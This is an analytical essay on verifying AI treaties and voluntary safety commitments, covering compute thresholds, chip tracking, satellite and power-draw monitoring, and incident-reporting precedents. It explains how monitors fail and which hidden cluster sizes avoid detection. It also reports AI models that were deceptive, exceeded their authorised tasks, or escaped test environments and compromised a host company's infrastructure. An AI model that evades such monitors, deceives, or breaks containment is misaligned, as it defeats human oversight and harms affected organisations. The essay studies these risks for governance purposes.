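The drafters of an AI treaty's inspection annex have to decide what inspectors should measure. Governments worry about what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A capability threshold addresses that worry directly, because the treaty's duties begin when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations a developer uses in training, which is easier to count.

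### What each kind of threshold misses

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. This is a serious problem for a ban, because a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a test already has a dangerous model, which a thief could copy. A developer can, however, estimate how much computation training will use before it starts, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable.

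Compute thresholds miss models that are small but dangerous. A specialised model trained on biological data may need far less computation than a general chatbot. A developer can also improve a finished model with a little more training, or by letting it work longer on each answer. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, because anyone can download many of them.

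A capability threshold would cover a small dangerous model and exclude a large harmless one, but only if the tests are good. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering exam questions about viruses is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. A company that wants to stay below the threshold can also test its models half-heartedly.

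The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. Its legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The developer may still build such a model but takes on extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents. MIRI's limit is a tenth of the EU's figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers may not train a model above it. Setting the threshold too low would therefore harm a company more under MIRI's rule, which would block a whole product, than under the EU's, which would add some paperwork.

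Some drafters would set the limit much higher than MIRI does. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four would ban training above a stated amount of compute, and the highest of these limits, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times MIRI's.

### How a fixed number goes out of date

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon takes slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train today.

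| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | EU's figure | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Banned |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Missed | Banned |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Missed | Banned |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | Missed | Allowed with approval |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | Missed | Allowed without approval |

The EU's threshold stops covering the model almost immediately, and MIRI's ban stops covering it after about two years. To keep covering it, governments would have to divide the limit by three every year. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests never had this problem, because the size of a 150-kiloton explosion didn't change between 1974 and 1990.

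The computation needed can also fall suddenly, which the average doesn't show. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. This is why MIRI's draft restricts both training and research into better training methods. A treaty that capped computation but not research would provide a few years of delay at most.

### What would inspectors have to check?

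To enforce a compute threshold, governments need to know where AI chips are and what training runs they are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and preventing misuse of supervised chips.

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could count chips as they leave the factory, and halt production if counting failed.

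Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell investigators where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has publicly catalogued hold only 15% of the chips.

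Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below that.

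Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a policy stops working. They put it at roughly 10,000 H100s for finding data centres that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is hiding data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Tracking new chips and supervising known ones have no such sharp limit, though both become more expensive as the threshold falls. The 10,000 figure is based on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

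The breaking point matters because fairly small clusters can exceed a low limit. The table shows how long different clusters would need to do so, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 29 days |
| 100 | 8 years | 10 months |
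| 16 | 50 years | 5 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. This is a good reason for MIRI's rule that any cluster of more than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. A higher training limit would be easier to enforce but would allow more capable models, so drafters have to decide on the limit and the inspections together.

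More efficient training makes the search harder every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips one month to train today would take about 3,700 chips one month in three years, and a data center that small is well below the size that satellites reliably find.

### Which methods work now?

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say the methods vary in maturity and call for more research and testing, including work that both countries would trust. Methods in the wider literature fit these categories fairly well.

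Oversight relies on human inspectors, who can visit declared sites, read records, interview staff and confirm that idle chips are switched off, all without new technology. The main obstacle is getting permission to enter. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that the US government could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. They suggest that these methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

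With proof-based methods, a company supplies evidence that others can test without seeing all its secrets. For example, an inspector could rerun a random piece of a declared training job and check whether the result matches. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes showing that chips are only running permitted models (inference) from showing that training stays within a limit, which is probably harder. A complete pause on training might therefore be easier to verify than a limit that lets some training continue, though it would be harder to negotiate.

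Infrastructure-based methods build the checking into the hardware or the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists several proposals, including security features on the chip and tamper-proof enclosures around it. Another option is to put sensors outside the chip. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson recorded the electric current drawn by an AI chip for 23.4 hours while it was idle, running models or training them. A program learned the patterns of current for idling and running models, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds.

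Those results are impressive, but the test was small. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than a thousand an hour. A worse problem is that the monitor needs a genuine sample of normal work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record that sample, the monitor can miss later training without any warning. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, so the monitor does not replace them.

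Companies could also report how they divide their computation between research, safety work and customers, and let outside auditors check the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes this as a first step towards slowing AI development, because unmonitored computation undermines almost any limit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, warn that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computation, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in five days. That error might be tolerable in a general slowdown but not in a ban.

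Checking a model's abilities is the least developed task, partly because companies don't want to hand over their models and governments don't want to reveal their most sensitive test questions. According to Lawfare, cryptographic methods can let a tester get a result without either side giving up its secrets. The non-profit OpenMined demonstrated this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the demonstration used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of public data in place of a confidential biology test, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Even a perfect version would only protect the test, and experts would still have to agree on what the score meant.

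Harack and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A government that wanted a verified pause sooner would have to rely on cruder methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the fallback when monitoring leaves doubts. Better verification tools would let more chips keep serving customers during a pause.

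### What happened to Anthropic's thresholds

AI companies have already tried setting capability thresholds before anyone could measure them well. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of ability, and implied that it would pause if it couldn't. It defined the first sets of safeguards in detail but deliberately left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

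The finished part of the policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but it never clearly defined the stricter safeguards. On 24 February 2026, 29 months after the policy's first version, it dropped the implied promise to pause and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) says the capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also blames slow government action and points out that no company can yet protect its models from the most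 capable state hackers. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy, report another reason. Crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to pause or pay for expensive safeguards, so it had an incentive to decide that its models hadn't crossed one. They also point out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

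In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make one if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they welcome its new public risk reports, which can cover models used only inside the company. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

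Anthropic's experience shows the risk of deferral. The company set the thresholds first and left the hardest safeguards for later, then removed the commitment when the time came to meet it. A treaty would be harder to change than a company's policy, but ambiguity about whether a threshold had been crossed would be a worse problem, because a government would have to accuse a rival on the basis of tests that the developers themselves find hard to interpret. On the other hand, if competition is what stops companies from pausing, they need an agreement that also binds their competitors.

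### Should the checking wait?

The best argument for waiting is that the science is immature. Inspection rules written this year might require a sensor that fails in a real data centre, or exclude a better one invented next year. A wrong threshold might also stay in place, because any government that benefits from it could refuse to change it. A technical body could instead choose the inspection methods later, after testing them.

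But a government could gain a great deal by crossing a threshold secretly. In the repeated game described earlier, the tolerable delay before detection fell to nine months when the temptation to cheat was large enough. That is less time than Avellar and Grunewald allow for even the simpler chip checks. US Vice President JD Vance raised a similar worry about rivals when an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development, wondering whether China would pause too.

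Waiting also makes some of the later checking harder. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. Every month of untracked sales makes that search larger. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days after entry into force to register their large clusters and move them into declared facilities. Drafters lose little by leaving the choice of sensor to a technical body, but chips that disappear before tracking starts may never be found.

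### How long could the gap last?

The break-even condition depends on two numbers, and both involve guesswork. Take a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP with no agreed checks, and suppose there is a one-in-three chance that both the United States and China obey it. If they do, it might be worth 90% as much as a verified ban, since suspicion would still cause some harm. If either cheats, its value might be −15% of a verified ban's, because the honest side loses ground. The average ratio of its value to a verified ban's is then 0.2. If the chance that both comply were 15%, the ratio would be about zero, and at 50% it would be about 0.4.

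Basic checks would include a chip register, inspectors with a right of entry, and a rule that operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot confirm. Governments might have these working in 18 months, since the chip checks take about a year to set up and a new agency has to hire staff. Automated monitoring could take 48 months, because the tools need a few years of work and the first inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 43 months even with an existing agency. Basic checks might provide 70% of the value of automated ones, and much of the shortfall would come from chips that operators have to leave idle.

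A value of 0.4 seems reasonable for capability thresholds that companies apply to themselves, because Anthropic introduced the safeguards it had defined but not the harder ones. The 60 months in the table is little more than a placeholder, because nobody knows when experts will agree on tests.

| Signed first | Added later | *v*/*w* | Closing time | Signing first is better if waiting would delay signature by more than |
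|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban without checks | Basic checks | 0.2 | 18 months | 14 months |
| Training ban without checks | Automated monitoring | 0.14 | 48 months | 41 months |
| Training ban with basic checks | Automated monitoring | 0.7 | 48 months | 14 months |
| Capability threshold judged by companies | Agreed tests | 0.4 | 60 months | 36 months |

The computation needed for a given capability would also fall by a factor of 81 over a 48-month gap, so the limit itself would have to be adjustable from the start.

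The closing times are the weakest part of these estimates. Governments that would need five years to accept inspectors before signing are unlikely to accept them within 18 months afterwards. A more useful measure is how much longer the same work could take after signing than before, with signing first still the better choice. At a ratio of 0.2, signing first is better only if basic checks take less than 1.25 times as long to settle afterwards, and the loss of leverage could easily delay them more than that. At 0.7, signing first would still be better even if automated monitoring took three times as long. Monitoring might even be ready sooner after signing, because inspectors already in the data centres could test the tools there.

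## Do promises to test models work without outside enforcement?

Since 2023, frontier AI companies have promised governments several times that they will test their models for dangerous abilities. None of these promises came with a stated penalty, so the companies' record gives some idea of what a testing duty achieves when enforcement is left for later. The record probably makes such duties look more effective than they are, because a company loses little by testing a model when the results are good. It is tempted to break its promise only when the results are bad or the release date is close.

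### What a testing promise has to settle

A company can keep a promise to "test models before release" and still defeat its purpose if the drafters leave out any of the terms below.

| Term | How a company could keep the words and miss the purpose |
|---|---|
| Which model | Test an early version and release a later one, or use a new model inside the company for months untested |
| Which tests | Pick quick tests, or withhold tools that a determined attacker would give the model |
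| Who tests | Hire an outside firm that it can replace after an unwelcome report |
| When | Test before the official launch but after weeks of public "preview" |
| What access | Give testers a few days with the public version, which refuses dangerous requests |
| What follows a bad result | Publish the result and release the model anyway |

Disputes about timing have already happened. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The dispute ended without a ruling because nobody had the authority to decide whether an experimental launch counted as a release.

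A tester's access determines much of what they can find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by researchers from more than two dozen institutes and companies, argues that auditors should have deep, secure access to information that companies keep private. It grades audits on a scale from short examinations of a single system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. By that standard, an auditor who can only question a public chatbot for a week learns very little.

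The hardest term to settle is how to respond to a bad test result. Creating an evaluator does not give anyone the authority to act on its findings, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. A government without that authority has to rely on emergency powers meant for other purposes.

### Five sets of promises

| Undertaking | Testing duty | Who tests | Stated consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
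| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test new frontier models before release | The company and outside experts | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | The company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | None |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | The government | None, though the government has used other powers |
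| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitor abilities and alignment during training and use | The company, with an outside auditor to assess its controls | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclose abilities and known risks, and support outside evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate" | The company and independent evaluators | None |

Seven companies made the 2023 commitments and nine more joined later. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues. In Seoul, companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them, much as Anthropic later dropped its implied promise to pause.

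The June 2026 framework followed an executive order that, according to Lawfare, says it does not create a licensing requirement. Within days the government showed that it could stop a release anyway. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls on 12 June to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them on 1 July.

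ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was regularly blocking model releases based on criteria it had not specified. This reverses the usual gap, because the government can impose severe consequences but companies have no published standard to meet. The federal testing centre also has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, considers too small for systematic assessments.

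The White House accord specifies in more detail who checks whom. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it.

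The accord partly resembles the auditing of listed companies' accounts, in which the auditor also reports to a board committee. However, American law requires that audit, a regulator inspects the auditors, and investors can sue over false figures. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the accord's auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable and considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered.

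In the text of the Paris Call on Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) page, all signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, checked by independent evaluators. The paragraph on developers weakens this to supporting outside evaluation where appropriate, in proportion to the risk and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing could cite its existing practice as a reason not to allow more.

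Some of the Paris text is more useful. Developers promise to be able to shut a model down during training and internal use, stages that most release-based promises don't cover. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would make it easier to see who had not tested. But of the six companies in the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic are on the Dutch government's list of Paris signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power.

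Courts could still punish some broken promises. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that announced a test it never ran might face a case even though its promise was voluntary. A regulator would struggle to bring a case over a promise as vague as "appropriate" testing.

### How well have companies kept their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

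This method rewards disclosure, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing scores badly, and one that writes at length about weak tests may do well. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found in mid-2025 that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for abilities such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism.

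Another assessment scored companies' published safety frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would have scored 51%, so most could improve a great deal without devising new practices. The scores measure the quality of the promises rather than compliance, and the assessment found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

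ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that developers have backslid over the past year and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had set themselves. ARI wants mandatory standards, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's change of policy is one example that supports it.

None of these studies shows that the promises caused the testing. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before it made any promises to the White House. To measure the effect of the promises, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that had made none, but by 2024 nearly every leading Western developer had made some.

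### Why did OpenAI shelve a model?

The best evidence for voluntary testing is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

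OpenAI ran the tests, disliked the results and dropped a planned release without any public order. It later said its stricter requirements were slowing releases, so the tests may have worked as intended.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. In July its agents had escaped from a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI, a research institute, notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced containment failures that summer. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so releasing one would have been bad for business. The government had forced a rival to withdraw two models in June, and OpenAI's president was at the White House to sign the accord the day after the news broke. Public reports don't show how much any of this influenced OpenAI.

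OpenAI also turned out to give up fairly little by this decision. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only weeks. The delay was also short in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests and released it in early August. A harder test would be a company giving up a model that put it well ahead of its rivals, with no replacement in sight. There is no clear public example of this.

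These cases may also be unrepresentative, because companies are happy to publicise a release they delayed for safety but have little reason to announce that they released a model despite a bad result. A company can also keep using a shelved model internally, where the model may still escape or sabotage work.

### Did the promises bring laws sooner?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any of the promises and more than two years before the first White House commitments. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy failed to get binding rules for the most general models replaced with codes of conduct, which would have turned what is now a legal duty into a promise.

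A Code of Practice published in July 2025 details the act's testing duty. Under the code, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models normally bring in independent evaluators and report to the Commission's AI Office. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties in the act apply either way. They took effect in August 2025, and the act delayed the Commission's power to fine these developers until August 2026. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe therefore postponed enforcement, but by only a year, and legislators had already set the date and the maximum fine.

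California took a different route, as Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*. Under SB 53, passed in 2025, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Legislators hoped the law would produce evidence for stricter rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

California's two AI audit laws of September 2026 do not require any company to undergo an audit. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out audits covered by the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). BSA, a software industry lobby, welcomed amendments in August that made it explicit that companies do not have to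 undergo audits and removed a proposed standards commission. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the verification law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

In July 2026, Illinois required major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). This requirement is the closest American counterpart to a promise to test models that is checked by outsiders.

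Voluntary practice seems to have made these laws easier to pass. SB 53 requires frameworks that many companies had already published, so they had less to fear from it. OpenAI supported both California audit laws, and in June it proposed a federal version of several state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Companies may prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, so their support doesn't necessarily show that the promises changed their minds.

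There is less evidence that the promises affected when the states passed their laws. California's governor cited recent incidents when he signed the audit laws, and the governor of Illinois cited the federal government's unwillingness to act. Both states legislated before the White House accord, so the accord cannot have sped up their laws.

The promises may be delaying legislation in Washington. The accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but it sets no date and names nobody to do it. Trump used the signing to argue that companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country will stick with self-regulation. But the administration also opposed new rules before the accord, so the accord may have given it a convenient argument without changing its policy.

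On balance, the promises probably supplied much of the laws' content, and incidents probably did more to determine when the laws arrived.

### Rules that an auditor can check

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security) that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Such constraints are attractive to drafters because auditors can often establish what a company did even when scientists disagree about how dangerous its model is.

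A hypothetical rule might read: *No company shall release a model until a registered evaluator has had the final version, with its refusals switched off, for 21 days, and the company has answered each finding in writing.* An auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released models, check the dates and read the answers. The rule covers most of the terms in the first table, and it would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro if it had also defined "release".

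A company could follow every step and still release something dangerous after giving a poor answer. Drafters could let a regulator extend the 21 days if an answer is inadequate, so that the company would at least not make the release decision alone. They would also have to keep the tests current. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit that used last year's tests could reassure everyone while missing newer risks.

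### What is a bare testing promise worth?

A testing duty helps mostly when a company finds that a model is dangerous and then fixes it or holds it back. The estimates below multiply a guess at the chance that a company tests adequately by a guess at the chance that it acts on a bad result. For the first, 70% without enforcement and 90% with it seem reasonable, since the leading companies already test. The second depends on how long acting would delay the release. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision suggests that companies will often accept a delay of weeks. The figure for a year's delay is much lower because of Anthropic's experience and the lack of any counterexample.

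| If fixing the model takes | Promise alone | Enforced duty | *v*/*w* | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.74 | 13 months |
| A year | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.19 | 39 months |
| An even mix of the two | 0.385 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 25 months |

The last column uses a closing time of 48 months because Illinois passed its audit law 36 months after the first White House commitments, and auditors might need another year to complete a first round. That figure is optimistic for the United States as a whole. California's register alone isn't due until 65 months after those commitments, and federal law still doesn't require audits.

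For the even mix, accepting promises in July 2023 was a mistake only if a working audit law would otherwise have arrived by about August 2025. Such a law seems unlikely to have arrived by then. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that required audits. Xinhua reports that he objected to standards based on model size, but doesn't report that he thought voluntary promises were enough.

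The case is weaker for test results that would require a company to hold a model back for a year. For those results, the promises did harm if they prevented a working law from being in place before about October 2026, which is easier to imagine. The ratio would also be lower in a treaty between rival states, because each government would have to trust tests run by the other's companies.

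## Can a duty to report AI incidents work without penalties?

Tests will miss some dangers, which developers will discover only when a model does harm. A duty to report incidents requires a company or government to tell others when that happens. This duty may need less enforcement than a limit on training or a duty to test, because whoever sends a warning often benefits from it too.

### When a warning helps the sender

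Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide whether Washington ordered it. American and Chinese security experts think either government might have only minutes to make such a decision, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A quick call from Washington would protect both countries. Economists call this a coordination problem, because both sides want the call to get through and mainly have to settle who calls whom.

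Warnings of this kind have continued even when relations were very bad. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes these as an often-cited model for an AI channel. A year later the two countries agreed to announce long-range missile launches in advance. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notices required by the New START arms treaty, which helped Americans keep track of its weapons. It said it would keep sending the launch notices, which keep Americans from mistaking a Russian test for an attack.

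Other incidents are more tempting to hide. Let *c* be the harm a government or company suffers by reporting, *r* the harm if others find out without a warning, and *q* the chance that they do. Reporting is the better choice when

*qr* > *c*

If *c* is 3 and *r* is 10, reporting is the better choice only for incidents with more than a 30% chance of coming out. A penalty that doubled *r* would lower this threshold to 15%, and so would legal protection that halved *c*. But penalties for not reporting do little when an incident is unlikely to come out. If the chance is only 5%, *r* would have to exceed 60 to make reporting the better choice.

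Reporting an AI incident can harm whoever reports it. It invites blame and lawsuits, may show attackers a weakness, and can scare off customers and investors. It can also expose military work. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and aircraft were in the air before a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to volunteer this to Beijing, which might never have heard about the cancelled operation.

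### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell any other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television broadcast a short statement that evening.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Experts negotiated the text and a companion treaty on emergency assistance in only four weeks in July and August 1986. They had a head start because the IAEA had published guidelines in early 1985 on which events to report and what information to exchange. Before Chernobyl, governments had shown little interest in making such rules binding. The guidelines are probably the best example of a pre-drafted text that was ready when a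 disaster created the political will for binding rules.

The negotiators took much of the technical content from the guidelines, including the kinds of information a state should send, but they still had to bargain over when a state must report. Under the convention, a state must report an accident that has released or may release radioactive material across a border, if this could be "of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it meets this test. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

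A state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, giving the time, place and nature of the accident. Each party names a contact point that must be available around the clock. The convention has no penalties and no compliance committee. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a party can opt out when it joins.

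The convention came into force on 27 October 1986, a month after it opened for signature, because it needed the consent of only three states and a state could consent just by signing. Article 13 also let any state declare that it would apply the convention provisionally before it was formally bound. Few treaties have taken effect so quickly, and its light duties were surely part of the reason.

More than 130 states have joined the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, but they have seldom had reason to use it. The clearest case is the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the day of the earthquake. The accident was on television worldwide, so Japan could hardly have hidden it. Even so, South Korea complained in April that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea.

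States have been less open about accidents they could deny. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied responsibility, and no state reported a release. The levels were too low to endanger people in most of Europe, so Russia might have argued that it had no duty to report anyway. In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian missile test killed at least five people, and several Russian stations in the test ban treaty's monitoring network soon stopped sending data.

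The convention seems to work for accidents that others will notice, as the formula predicts. It also shows that a treaty can leave technical details for later without much trouble. In 1989 the IAEA issued a manual on how to send notices, and a seven-level scale for the severity of nuclear events followed in 1990.

### Late reports of disease

The International Health Regulations have been used much more. The current version, adopted in 2005, gives a government 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization if the event may be an international emergency. Officials consider whether the event has serious effects on public health, is unusual, could spread abroad or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report it if at least two of the four are true. They must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

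WHO can also act on unofficial reports, and a government asked about one must give a first reply within 24 hours. These rules make an outbreak harder to hide, without punishing anyone. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from health officials in Wuhan and a post on a disease-monitoring service. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese authorities then closed a laboratory for "rectification" the day after its scientists published the virus's genome.

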